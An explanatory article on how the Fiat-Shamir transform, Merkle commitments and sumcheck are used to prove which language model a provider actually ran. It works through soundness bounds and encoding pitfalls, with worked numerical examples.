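# The Fiat-Shamir transform in verifiable language model inference

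## Checking a model's answer by random challenge

The Fiat-Shamir transform is a cryptographic technique that turns a two-party conversation into a document that one party can write alone. Normally, a prover makes a claim and a verifier tests it with random questions. With the transform, the prover instead computes each question by applying a hash function, a public scrambling function, to the conversation so far. Anyone can later recompute the questions and check the answers. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published the idea in 1986 as a way to build digital signatures. It is now a standard part of verifiable inference, which aims to let a company that runs a language model for others prove that it ran the model it promised.

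Such a proof is needed because a client who pays for a named model and sends a prompt "receives text and nothing else", as Solberg (2026) writes in *Sable*. The provider can save money in ways the client cannot see. It can route the request to a smaller or older model, or store the same model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) at lower precision, which takes less memory and runs faster. It can also replace the hidden prompt, the instructions that precede the user's text, with a cheaper one, or drop the early part of a long conversation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that a provider could skip layers, reduce the budget for hidden reasoning or return a cached answer to an earlier, similar request. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, point out that a provider could also retrain the model or slip in a prompt to bias its replies. Someone other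 than the developer may also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that substitute a model and attackers who tamper with the output on its way to the client.

A client can detect some substitutions by reading the replies, but not all. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their reduced-precision copies, and accuracy stayed near 50%, which is what guessing would give. Swapping in a different model is easier to detect. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimated a substituted share of 0.53 when every reply came from another base model, against 0.04 when the provider had only changed a sampling setting. But a provider can substitute on a small fraction of requests, and *API-TAIL*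 (2026) treats this as the hard and economically relevant case. Substitution probably does happen in practice. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint check, although the researchers count a fingerprint match as support for substitution, not proof. All of this evidence concerns an endpoint over many requests, so a client who wants to know where one particular reply came from needs a different method.

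### Commit, challenge, response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-2-70B). Each layer multiplies the lists by its weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens, producing intermediate numbers called activations. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one weighted by score. The model appends that token to the text and runs again to produce the next. This process, called autoregressive generation, is slow because each step needs the token from the previous one. Someone who already has the finished reply can recompute all the activations faster by feeding in the prompt and reply together and processing them in one parallel pass. *VeriLLM* (Wang,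 Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the work in that pass at about 1% of the original inference.

The activations and chosen tokens together make up the trace of the inference, which a provider can offer for inspection. Suppose the provider divides the model into seven blocks of consecutive layers. One run then produces eight sets of boundary values, $u_0$ to $u_7$, where block 1 turns $u_0$ into $u_1$, block 2 turns $u_1$ into $u_2$, and so on.

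1. The provider sends the reply with a commitment, a short value that fixes all eight sets.
2. The verifier picks two blocks at random, say 3 and 6.
3. The provider reveals $u_2$, $u_3$, $u_5$ and $u_6$, shows that these are the values it committed to, and justifies both blocks. That means showing that block 3, with the promised weights, really turns $u_2$ into $u_3$, and likewise for block 6.

A verifier who has the weights can do the justifying by recomputing the two blocks. Otherwise the provider supplies a cryptographic proof for each.

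Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, built a system of this kind that splits the small model TinyLlama into 47 chunks and Llama-2-70B into 163. It checks randomly chosen chunks and always checks the first and last, to tie the committed values to the client's prompt and to the reply. Without those two checks, a provider could commit to a correct run on a different prompt.

The check depends on the provider committing before the verifier chooses which blocks to test. Suppose the verifier names blocks 3 and 6 first. The provider makes up $u_2$, runs block 3 on it and records the result as $u_3$. It then makes up $u_5$, runs block 6 and records $u_6$. The other boundary values can be anything. When the provider commits to these values, every opening passes, although it ran only two of the seven blocks and took the reply from a cheaper model. Checking the last block as well makes the fraud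 more work but doesn't rule it out, since, as Lim and Yong note, a provider can run an honest final step on a fabricated input. If the commitment comes first, the provider has to choose which blocks to falsify without knowing which ones the verifier will check.

### Fixing the trace with a hash tree

Commitments of this kind use hash functions. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. Anyone can compute it, and the same input always gives the same output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, a property called collision resistance. Changing one bit of the input produces an output with no visible relation to the old one.

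The crudest commitment is a single hash of all eight boundary sets. To check one of them, though, the verifier would need the other seven. A Merkle tree avoids this. The provider hashes each set separately to get $h_0, \dots, h_7$, then hashes neighbours in pairs until one value remains:

$$h_{01}=H(h_0,h_1),\quad h_{0123}=H(h_{01},h_{23}),\quad \text{root}=H(h_{0123},h_{4567}).$$

The root is the commitment. To open $u_5$, the provider sends $u_5$ itself and three hashes, $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$, which form the opening path. The verifier works upwards:

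$$h_5=H(u_5),\quad h_{45}=H(h_4,h_5),\quad h_{4567}=H(h_{45},h_{67}),\quad \text{root}=H(h_{0123},h_{4567}).$$

If the last value equals the root the verifier received earlier, the verifier accepts $u_5$ as the committed value. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one hash to the path, so a tree with a million leaves has paths of twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. This slow growth matters because traces are large. Solberg counts about $6\times10^{11}$ committed numbers for one 16,384-token sequence through a model with 32 billion parameters.

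A provider could open leaf 5 to a different value only by finding a collision somewhere along the path. Cryptographers call this property binding. A commitment can also be hiding, if it reveals nothing about the values before the provider opens them. A plain hash does not guarantee this, because someone who can guess a value can check the guess by hashing it. Song therefore mixes a random salt into each leaf, and also mixes in the leaf's address so that a value from one place in the trace cannot pass for a value from another.

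The provider also needs to commit to the weights, or "the promised weights" in step 3 would mean nothing. It makes this commitment once per model and publishes it. For FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and then serves roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Lim and Yong caution that such a commitment binds particular weights, not a product name, so if the provider registers its own model, someone else still has to confirm that those weights are the ones it advertises.

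### Public coins, completeness and soundness

In the seven-block check, the verifier contributes only two random block numbers. It keeps no secret, so anyone who saw the messages could reach the same verdict. Such a protocol is called a public-coin protocol.

Some checks work only if the provider does not know the challenge. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) have the user hide a few "sentinel" tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt and compare the model's scores at those positions with a precomputed list. A provider that knew the positions could run the model on the sentinels alone and return arbitrary numbers for everything else. The positions therefore cannot come from a public calculation, because the provider could do the same calculation.

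Completeness and soundness error describe how well a protocol works. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts an honest prover, and it should be close to 1. Song asks that an honest service fail to produce a proof for at most one reply in $2^{20}$, about a million. The soundness error is the highest probability, over all prover strategies, that the verifier accepts a false claim. If a provider skips block 4 by copying $u_3$ into $u_4$ and computes the rest honestly, a verifier that opens two random blocks of the seven misses the false one with probability 5/7.

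Interpreting a soundness figure requires knowing what counts as a false claim. Song aims for an error of at most $2^{-40}$, but by default the guarantee covers only replies in which at least half of the computation, weighted by cost, is wrong, or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could therefore cheat on slightly less than half in every reply without violating the guarantee.

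### Three ways to check a reply

The seven-block protocol is a sampled audit in which the provider commits to the whole trace and proves a random part of it. On one TinyLlama trace, Lim and Yong needed 277 seconds to commit to the trace and prove seven of the 47 chunks, compared with 1,256 seconds for all of them. The proof was 1.8 MiB for seven chunks and 26 MiB for all 47. The sampled audit gives no guarantee about the 40 unproved chunks.

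A full proof covers every step, and the verifier can check it without the model's weights. Such proofs used to be very slow for large models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second for the same model on a single H100 GPU. Pogorelec reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, with an overhead of 72 to 94 times normal serving per GPU. That overhead is still too high for routine traffic, though perhaps not for occasional checks.

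These proofs cover exact integer arithmetic, but production systems use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. Solberg converts a model to integers and finds that its top-scoring token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. If a provider serves the original model but proves the integer version, the proof does not cover the computation that produced the reply.

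Re-execution takes the least computation of the three for anyone who holds the weights. In the TOPLOC scheme of Ong and colleagues, the provider encodes the largest activations of the final layer as it generates text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in one parallel pass and compares the activations. The scheme allows a margin because machines round differently even when the provider is honest, and it uses the largest activations because rounding disturbs them least. In tests on three models, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false positives, at up to 100 times the speed of the original inference. The client of a closed model has no weights to run, so it would have to trust whoever does the re-execution, which Wang and colleagues name as the scheme's weak point.

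Sampled audits and full proofs can both be public-coin protocols. The challenge in an audit is a list of block numbers. In a full proof, it is a series of random numbers at which the prover must evaluate polynomials that encode the computation. A false computation gives a different polynomial, which agrees with the right one at very few points. A hash can generate either kind of challenge, so the Fiat-Shamir transform applies to both. A TOPLOC check of a single reply contains no challenge for the transform to replace. The only random step is the checker's choice of which replies to re-run, and the deterrent depends on the provider not knowing which ones.

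### What a live verifier costs

In an interactive check, the client's device has to stay online after it receives the reply so that it can send the challenge, and the provider has to keep the trace until the challenge arrives. A second client who wants to check the same reply must start a new session.

The evidence also convinces only the client who issued the challenge. If the client saves the conversation and shows it to a regulator, the regulator cannot tell whether the client drew blocks 3 and 6 at random after the commitment or agreed on them with the provider beforehand. If they had agreed beforehand, the fraud described above would have produced an equally good record. Lim and Yong therefore require authenticated evidence of the exchange before a third party may rely on a live challenge. This is a serious limitation, because some of the uses Anthropic has in mind, such as checking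 compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, depend on convincing outsiders.

Interactive challenges also add delay. A sampled audit needs one challenge, so it takes one round trip. Full proofs often use sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum to one evaluation of a polynomial at a random point. Sumcheck takes one round for each variable, so a sum over $2^{25}$ terms takes 25 rounds. With a tenth of a second per round trip and one such sum for each of 64 layers, the parties would spend 160 seconds waiting for messages. Solberg's prover finishes its entire proof for 4,096 tokens through a 64-layer model in 92.5 seconds. It computes its challenges on the GPU to avoid a trip to the host processor during the proving pass.

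In a public-coin protocol the verifier supplies only random numbers, and the output of a good hash function looks random. The provider can therefore replace the verifier's numbers with a hash of its commitment, the prompt and the reply. It reads the block numbers off the hash and attaches the openings to the reply as one file. A regulator who receives the file a year later can recompute the hash and get the same blocks. The provider must still commit before it sees the challenge, because the commitment is an input to the hash. But a provider that dislikes the blocks it gets can change the commitment and hash again.

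## How a challenge is derived from the transcript

The transform began with a smart card that Fiat and Shamir described in *How To Prove Yourself*. The card proves its identity to a card reader without revealing the secret numbers $s_1,\dots,s_k$ it holds. All arithmetic is modulo $n$, meaning that only the remainder after division by $n$ counts. Only the card's issuer knows the two prime factors of $n$. Anyone can compute the public numbers $v_1,\dots,v_k$ from the holder's name and other details, and the issuer picks the secrets so that $s_j^2v_j=1$. One round of identification has four steps.

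1. The card picks a random number $r$ and sends $x=r^2$.
2. The reader sends back $k$ random bits.
3. The card multiplies $r$ by every $s_j$ whose bit is 1 and sends the product $y$.
4. The reader multiplies $y^2$ by every $v_j$ whose bit is 1 and checks that the result is $x$.

An impostor who knew the bits in advance could pass without any secrets by choosing $y$ first and computing $x$ from it. A provider can cheat in the same way if the verifier names the blocks too early. Over $t$ rounds, the chance of guessing every bit is $2^{-kt}$. Fiat and Shamir considered a chance of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, low enough for an identity card.

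Fiat and Shamir also noticed that the reader's bits carry no information and matter only because the card cannot predict them. To sign a message $m$ without the reader, the card computes $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for all rounds at once, hashes them together with $m$, and uses the first $kt$ bits of the output in place of the reader's bits. The signature consists of those bits and the answers $y_1,\dots,y_t$. Anyone can check it by computing each $x_i$ from $y_i$ and the bits, then confirming that the hash gives the same bits. Unlike the record of a live identification, a signature can therefore convince a judge. However, the signer can privately try different values of $r$ until the hash gives favorable bits, so Fiat and Shamir raised $kt$ from 20 to at least 72.

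### The general algorithm

Designers have since applied the same substitution to protocols with many rounds, usually each in their own way. In the August version of *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Orrù (2026) complained that every new specification repeats the security analysis and reintroduces the same bugs. The current version (Orrù and Yun, 2026), dated 2 November, is still an Internet Research Task Force draft, so details may change.

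The draft treats the hash function as an object with a running state. *Absorbing* data mixes it into the state, and *squeezing* reads output from the state.

1. Start the state from a session identifier, a 32-byte string that stands for the protocol and the application.
2. Absorb the statement, which is the public claim to be proved.
3. In each round $i$, compute the message $m_i$ as in the interactive protocol, absorb it, add it to the proof, and squeeze out the challenge $c_i$.
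4. Add the last message to the proof and stop.

Written as one formula, with $\|$ for joining strings end to end, the challenge is

$$c_i=\text{decode}\big(H(\text{id}\,\|\,\text{padding}\,\|\,\text{enc}(\text{statement})\,\|\,\text{enc}(m_1)\,\|\cdots\|\,\text{enc}(m_i))\big).$$

The whole input to $H$ is the transcript, although Orrù and Yun reserve that word for the messages and challenges.

The proof contains the messages but not the challenges, so the verifier recomputes them. It already has the session identifier and the statement. It reads $m_1$ from the proof, absorbs it, squeezes out $c_1$, and repeats this for each later message. It then runs the interactive verifier's checks on the messages and the recomputed challenges. The prover therefore cannot submit a challenge of its own choosing. Lim and Yong tested this in their sampled audit by taking a valid proof, supplying a challenge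 that selected a different set of chunks, and confirming that the verifier rejected it.

In the seven-block audit, the statement consists of the weight commitment, the prompt and the reply. The first message is the Merkle root of the boundary values, the challenge is a pair of block numbers, and the second message contains the openings. A complete system has more rounds. Song's FlashProve-Next first hashes the model commitment, the request, the full visible reply, random values from client and server, and the root of the trace, among other things. This hash determines which parts of the computation the provider must prove. The provider then commits to the details of those parts, and later challenges are used to tie them to the committed weights, check them by sumcheck, and select the positions at which the provider opens its polynomial commitments. Because the first hash includes the reply,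 the provider cannot change a visible token afterwards and keep the same selection.

Song derives each new challenge by hashing only the previous challenge and the new message, not the whole transcript. The new challenge still depends on all earlier messages because the previous challenge does.

### Absorbing and squeezing

SHA-256 always returns 256 bits, but a proof may need thousands of challenges of different lengths. Orrù and Yun use hash functions that can return output of any length. One of their two choices is SHAKE128, from the SHA-3 family.

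SHAKE128 is a *sponge* function with a 200-byte state, divided into a *rate* of 168 bytes and a *capacity* of 32. To absorb a block, it combines 168 bytes of input with the rate and then scrambles all 200 bytes with a fixed permutation. To squeeze, it reads bytes from the rate, scrambling the state again if the output is longer than 168 bytes. Input and output never touch the capacity directly. A plain sponge absorbs all its input before producing any output, but a *duplex* sponge can alternate between the two, as a protocol with several rounds requires.

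The capacity matters because anyone can compute the permutation in either direction. A prover who controlled all 200 bytes of the state could pick a convenient output and run the permutation backwards to find the input that produces it. The capacity prevents this by keeping 32 of those bytes out of the prover's direct control. The prover could still look for two inputs that leave the same capacity, then use the next block to bring both to the same state. But finding such a pair takes about $2^{128}$ attempts for a 256-bit capacity, which matches the 128-bit security that Orrù and Yun aim for.

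Each squeeze in the draft works on a copy of the state, so the original can keep absorbing. Rehashing the whole transcript for every challenge would give the same bytes, but the work would grow with the square of the number of rounds. To save a little more work, the draft pads the 32-byte session identifier with 136 zero bytes to fill exactly one block, so a provider can compute the state after that block once and reuse it for every proof in the same context.

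### Encoding the messages

Absorbing adds no separators, so absorbing "ab" and then "c" gives the same state as absorbing "abc". If a provider absorbed the prompt "2+2=" and the reply "4" as plain text, the challenges would be the same as those for the prompt "2+2" and the reply "=4", so the hash would no longer determine which conversation the proof is about.

Orrù and Yun therefore require a prefix-free encoding, in which the encoding of one value is never the beginning of the encoding of another. Fixed-width fields already satisfy this. For variable-length text, a four-byte count in front is enough. The first conversation then starts with the number 4 and the second with the number 3, so their encodings differ whatever text follows.

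Every value must also have exactly one encoding. Suppose a protocol works modulo 101 and stores each number in one byte. The bytes 5, 106 and 207 all leave the remainder 5 when divided by 101. If the verifier accepted all three, a prover could write the same message in three ways and choose among the three resulting challenges. The verifier must therefore reject any number of 101 or more, and any bytes left over at the end of the proof. Orrù includes both mistakes among the test cases that a correct verifier must reject.

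### From hash output to a number

The hash returns bytes, but the protocol may need a number from 0 to 100. One can read the bytes as an integer and take the remainder modulo 101, but with a single byte this makes some challenges noticeably more likely than others. Since a byte has $256=2\cdot101+54$ possible values, each remainder from 0 to 53 comes from three byte values and each from 54 to 100 from only two. For example, the challenge 7 has probability 3/256, or 1.17%, while the challenge 80 has probability 2/256, or 0.78%.

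Cryptographers measure this bias by the statistical distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ from its value under a fair draw. If $N$ equally likely values are reduced modulo $M$ and $\rho$ is the remainder of $N$ divided by $M$, the distance is

$$\frac{\rho\,(M-\rho)}{N M}\;\le\;\frac{M}{4N}.$$

Reducing one byte modulo $M=101$ gives a challenge whose statistical distance from uniform is $54\cdot47/(256\cdot101)\approx0.098$. A prover who hopes for a challenge from 0 to 53 gets one 63.3% of the time instead of 53.5%. Drawing 192 bits instead of 8 removes almost all of this advantage, because the distance falls below $2^{-187}$.

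By default, Orrù and Yun squeeze 16 bytes more than they need to store a number below $M$, which keeps the bias to at most $2^{-128}$. When $M$ is 101, they squeeze 17 bytes. They permit shorter draws if the bias does not exceed the soundness error of the interactive protocol, because the bias adds to that error. For example, a two-round sumcheck modulo 101 has a soundness error of at most 2/101, or about 0.02. Two bytes would be enough, since their bias is about 0.0002, but one byte would not.

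Another remedy is to throw away any byte of 202 or more and draw again, which leaves no bias. Orrù advises against it because the running time would depend on the hashed data, which is private in some applications.

Real proofs use much larger ranges than 101. Song draws most challenges from a field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide) of about $2^{192}$ elements. Each element consists of three numbers modulo $p=2^{64}-2^{32}+1$. Under Orrù and Yun's default rule, each number would take 24 bytes of hash output, so one challenge would take 72 bytes.

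### From hash output to a list of positions

A sampled audit needs positions in the trace, and some positions should come up more often than others because they stand for more work. Song reads 192 bits of hash output as an integer $U$ and computes

$$J=\left\lfloor \frac{U\,C}{2^{192}}\right\rfloor,$$

where $C$ is the total cost of the pool and the brackets mean rounding down. This cuts the range of $U$ into $C$ nearly equal stretches, one for each unit of cost. If block 4 of the seven costs three units and the others cost one each, then $C=9$, and the values 3, 4 and 5 of $J$ all select block 4.

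Multiplying instead of taking remainders still leaves a bias. If the seven blocks took equal compute and the draw were a single byte, four blocks would get 37 byte values each and three would get 36. As before, the actual draw is long enough to make the difference harmless. Song proves that all the draws for one reply together add at most $2^{-107}$ to the probability that a false claim survives the sampling.

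Independent draws can also select the same block twice. In the seven-block audit, two independent draws miss a single false block with probability 36/49, or 73%, compared with 71% for two different blocks. To select two different blocks, a protocol can draw one number below 21 and use it to pick from a list of the 21 possible pairs. Song keeps the duplicates, so that the number of checks is always the same and reveals nothing about the hidden computation.

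When several machines produce the evidence, they can share a challenge. In VeriLLM, Wang and colleagues have each machine post the Merkle root of its activations, and they hash all the roots together into a seed that determines the sampled positions. They argue that no participant can predict the positions when it commits, but this holds only for a machine that posts while other roots are still missing. The last machine to post already has all the other roots, so it can compute the seed its own root would produce before posting it.

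### A sumcheck run with hashed challenges

Full proofs need field elements mainly for sumcheck, in which the prover claims that a polynomial $f$ in $v$ variables has a certain sum over all $2^v$ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. Each round eliminates one variable.

Let $f(x,y)=3x+5y+2xy$, with arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are 0, 3, 5 and 10, which sum to 18.

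In the first round the prover leaves $x$ open and adds up the two choices of $y$:

$$g_1(X)=f(X,0)+f(X,1)=8X+5.$$

The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=5+13=18$. Suppose the hash then yields the challenge 7. Since $g_1(7)=61$, the claim about four values has become a claim about two, namely $f(7,0)+f(7,1)=61$.

In the second round the prover sends

$$g_2(Y)=f(7,Y)=19Y+21,$$

and the verifier checks that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=21+40=61$. Suppose the next challenge is 4. Then $g_2(4)=97$, and all that remains is the claim $f(7,4)=97$. It is true, because $21+20+56=97$.

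If the two parties follow Orrù and Yun's encoding rules, the hash input grows as shown here, with numbers in hexadecimal.

| Added to the hash input | Meaning | Challenge that follows |
|---|---|---|
| session identifier and 136 zero bytes | protocol, field and application | |
| `12` | claimed sum, 18 | |
| `02 00 00 00` | number of variables, 2 | |
| commitment to $f$ | the polynomial in question | |
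| `05 08` | first message, $8X+5$ | 7 |
| `15 13` | second message, $19Y+21$ | 4 |

The challenge 4 is derived from the middle of the conversation, from the session identifier to the last row. The prover cannot prepare the second message before it knows the first challenge, 7, because the message's coefficients depend on it. The proof consists of the four bytes `05 08 15 13` and whatever the verifier needs to confirm $f(7,4)$. Here the verifier can compute that value itself. In a real system, $f$ is secret or too large for the verifier to evaluate, so the prover instead shows that the committed polynomial equals 97 at that point.

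Now suppose the prover claims a sum of 20. The honest first message would fail the check, so the prover sends $10X+5$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. At the challenge 7 this gives 75, where the true value is 61. The prover's next message must add up to 75, so it sends $33Y+21$. At the challenge 4 this gives 153, or 52 modulo 101, and the verifier rejects because $f(7,4)$ is 97. The false claim could have passed only if the false line and the true one had the same value at one of the challenges. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 in each round. In a field of $2^{192}$ elements, the chance is negligible.

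The prover can shorten its message by sending only the constant 5. Since $g_1(0)+g_1(1)$ must equal 18, the verifier can compute the other coefficient as $18-2\cdot5=8$. This halves the proof, but the hash input must then include the 18. Otherwise, a prover could choose the claimed sum after seeing the challenges. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), a report by the security firm OtterSec, documents this error in several proof systems.

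The prover's work is also modest. Starting from the table (0, 3, 5, 10), the prover uses the challenge 7 to merge neighbours into $0+7\cdot3=21$ and $5+7\cdot5=40$, then uses the challenge 4 to merge those into $21+4\cdot19=97$. Each round halves the table, so the prover processes fewer than twice the original number of entries across all rounds.

### Chaining the runs through a network

Any table of $2^v$ numbers determines a polynomial like $f$, called the table's multilinear extension. It has degree at most one in each variable and reproduces the table when every variable is 0 or 1. A provider can extend a matrix of weights or a list of activations this way, then prove statements about the whole table by evaluating the extension at random points.

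Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. If a layer multiplies activations $A$ by weights $B$ to get $C$, each entry of $C$ is a sum of products, and the same relation holds for the extensions:

$$\tilde C(r,s)=\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}^{\ell}}\tilde A(r,k)\,\tilde B(k,s).$$

Here $r$ and $s$ can be any points, not only those that index rows and columns of the matrix. A claim about one value of $\tilde C$ is a claim about a sum, which sumcheck can check. For rows of 8,192 activations, $\ell$ is 13, so sumcheck takes 13 rounds and ends with one claimed value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde B$.

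The provider can justify the value of $\tilde B$ by opening its published weight commitment. The value of $\tilde A$ is harder to justify, because the activations entering this layer are the output of the previous layer. The provider therefore runs another sumcheck on that value, which reduces it to a claim about the layer before. This process continues backwards through the model until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier has. This is the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It saves the provider from committing to the activations between layers, because the claim left at the end of each sumcheck is justified by the next one.

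The drawback is that all the layers must share one long transcript. The challenges for layer 41 determine the point at which the provider must justify layer 40, and these challenges depend on every message about the layers above. In the earlier example of a 64-layer model, the hash has to supply 1,600 challenges in strict order.

A layer's output in a language model usually goes to the next layer and also bypasses it through a direct connection, so the provider may have to prove two claims about the same activations at different points. If the claimed values are $a$ and $b$, the parties can draw another challenge $\gamma$ and run a single sumcheck for $a+\gamma b$.

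Rounding and activation functions are not low-degree polynomials, so a provider can instead use a table of all permitted input-output pairs and prove that each pair in the computation appears in it. One common method, LogUp, turns this check into an equation between two sums of fractions whose denominators contain a random challenge. The provider must commit to its pairs before drawing the challenge, because otherwise it could search for pairs that satisfy the equation but are not in the table.

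## Why the transform is sound with one challenge

A live verifier draws its challenges at random, but a hash function computes its output from its input by a public formula. Cryptographers usually prove results about the transform by replacing the hash function with an idealised one, the random oracle. *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (Don, Fehr and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an imaginary entity that has picked $H$ uniformly at random from all functions with the given sets of inputs and outputs. The only way to learn $H(x)$ is to send the oracle $x$, which counts as one query.

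An equivalent oracle that fills in the function as it goes is easier to reason about. It starts with an empty table. For each new input, it draws a uniformly random output, independent of all earlier ones, and stores the pair. If the input comes up again, it returns the stored output. All provers and verifiers use the same table.

No real hash function is a random oracle. Mittelbach and Venturi note in *Fiat–Shamir for Highly Sound Protocols is Instantiable* that some schemes are provably secure with a random oracle yet insecure with every real hash function. A proof in this model is therefore evidence that a real system is secure, but it does not guarantee it.

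### Counting the prover's chances

In a protocol with one challenge, the prover sends a first message $a$ about a statement $x$, receives a challenge $c$ and sends an answer $z$. The verifier then applies a public rule to these four values.

For a false statement $x$ and a first message $a$, a challenge is favourable if some answer to it would make the verifier accept. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest fraction of challenges that are favourable, taken over all false statements and first messages. This is the soundness error of the live protocol, because a live prover must fix $x$ and $a$ before receiving a single random challenge. In the seven-block audit with one false block, $\varepsilon$ is 5/7.

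Now let the prover compute $c=H(x,a)$ itself, with at most $Q$ queries before it outputs a proof.

1. When the prover queries $(x,a)$ for a false $x$, the query itself contains the statement and the message. The set of favourable challenges is therefore settled before the oracle returns anything.
2. If the query is new, the output is uniform and independent of everything so far, so it is favourable with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This holds even if the prover chose the query after studying all the earlier outputs.
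3. If the query is old, the prover gets the same output again and gains nothing.
4. The verifier makes one query of its own to check the proof, so there are at most $Q+1$ draws in total.
5. The verifier accepts a false statement only if $H(x,a)$ is favourable, so at least one of those draws must have been favourable.

It follows that

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false statement}]\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^{Q+1}\;\le\;(Q+1)\,\varepsilon .$$

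A prover can come close to this limit by picking a false statement and trying different first messages until one yields a favourable challenge. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible challenges is favourable for each message, this attack succeeds within $Q$ tries with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^Q$.

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With $\varepsilon=2^{-128}$ and $2^{64}$ queries, it is about $2^{-64}$, or one in 18 quintillion. For the same number of queries, $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$ gives a bound of $2^{24}$, which doesn't limit the probability because it is greater than 1.

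An error of $2^{-40}$ would still be small enough against a live verifier. A prover that opened a new session every second for a year would have about one chance in 35,000 of succeeding, and the verifier would see about 30 million failures. With the Fiat-Shamir transform, the same prover can make its attempts offline, where the verifier doesn't see the failures. It needs about $2^{40}$ attempts. If each attempt takes one hash, a machine that computes a billion hashes a second can make them all in 18 minutes.

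A designer must therefore account for the queries in advance. Song targets a final error of at most $2^{-40}$ against $2^{64}$ queries, so the error for each challenge must be at most about $2^{-104}$. The bound above does not by itself cover FlashProve-Next, which has many challenges, because the soundness error generally gets worse as rounds are added, as Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026) point out.

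### What the proof takes for granted

The argument applies only to public-coin verifiers, so it does not cover checks that depend on a secret, such as the sentinel check of Pal and colleagues.

The hash input must also include the statement being proved, $x$. In an inference proof, the provider writes the reply, so it can choose the false statement as well as the message that supports it. The bound covers such provers, which cryptographers call adaptive, because $x$ is part of the input. If the audit hashed only the Merkle root, a provider could first find a root that yields convenient blocks and then pick the reply, and step 1 would fail.

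Different traces can have the same Merkle root. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two such traces and open whichever one suited the challenge, so every challenge would be favourable and $\varepsilon$ would be 1. Cryptographers call a protocol an argument if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, and a proof if it is sound against all provers.

For arguments, the same bound follows from a different proof, which Liu and Zhandry give in *Revisiting Post-Quantum Fiat-Shamir* before they turn to quantum computers. An attacker can use a prover that fools the transformed protocol with probability $p$ to attack a live verifier. The attacker runs the prover and simulates the oracle. It guesses which query the final proof will rest on, forwards the first message in that query to the live verifier, and returns the live challenge as the oracle's output. The prover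 cannot tell the difference, because live challenges and oracle outputs are both uniformly random. The guess is right with probability $1/(Q+1)$, and when it is, a proof that fools the transformed protocol also convinces the live verifier. The live attack therefore succeeds with probability at least $p/(Q+1)$, so $p$ is at most $(Q+1)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the live soundness error against provers with limited computing power.

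Uniform outputs matter more here than in a live check, because the prover can exploit a small bias on every query. If the challenge has statistical distance $\delta$ from uniform, the bound becomes $(Q+1)(\varepsilon+\delta)$. The largest bias that Orrù allows by default, $2^{-128}$, adds $2^{-64}$ over $2^{64}$ queries. Song's sampling has a bias of at most $2^{-107}$, which adds at most $2^{-43}$ over the same number of queries and is still within the target of $2^{-40}$.

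The counting proof needs a finite query limit $Q$, because with unlimited queries the obvious attack eventually succeeds whenever $\varepsilon$ is above zero. The proof puts no other limit on the prover's computing power. Song counts every new query to the challenge hash over the service's lifetime, including those for proofs that the provider abandons or retries. Honest proving alone may use up to $2^{60}$ of the $2^{64}$ queries allowed. Hashing the trace does not count towards this limit, because it produces no challenges. Song has a separate limit of $2^{80}$ for hash queries of all kinds.

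The figure of $2^{64}$ is a judgement about how many hashes a cheating provider can compute. One machine at a billion hashes a second would need 585 years to compute that many, but a million such machines would need about five hours. An interactive error of $2^{-128}$ leaves some room for the figure to be too low, because the bound is still about $2^{-48}$ against $2^{80}$ queries.

### When the claim is true but worthless

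Soundness limits how often a verifier accepts a false claim. For a closed model, this is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the claim is almost always true.

The client of such a model knows the prompt, the reply, a short commitment to the weights and the root of the trace. Taken literally, the claim is that some weights and some trace exist that match the two hashes and lead from the prompt to the reply. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, but a 256-bit hash has only $2^{256}$ possible values, so an enormous number of settings share any given hash. Some of them would very likely produce whatever reply the provider took from its cheaper model. Similarly, there are $2^{128{,}000}$ ways to commit to a single trace with 1,000 leaves and a 128-bit salt in each, so almost any 256-bit string is the root of some version of that trace.

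Nobody could find these other weights or salts, but the claim is true because they exist. As Song puts it, "Plain soundness is vacuous here". If the verifier holds the weights and the sampling rule is deterministic, the claim can be false, because the model either produces the reply or does not.

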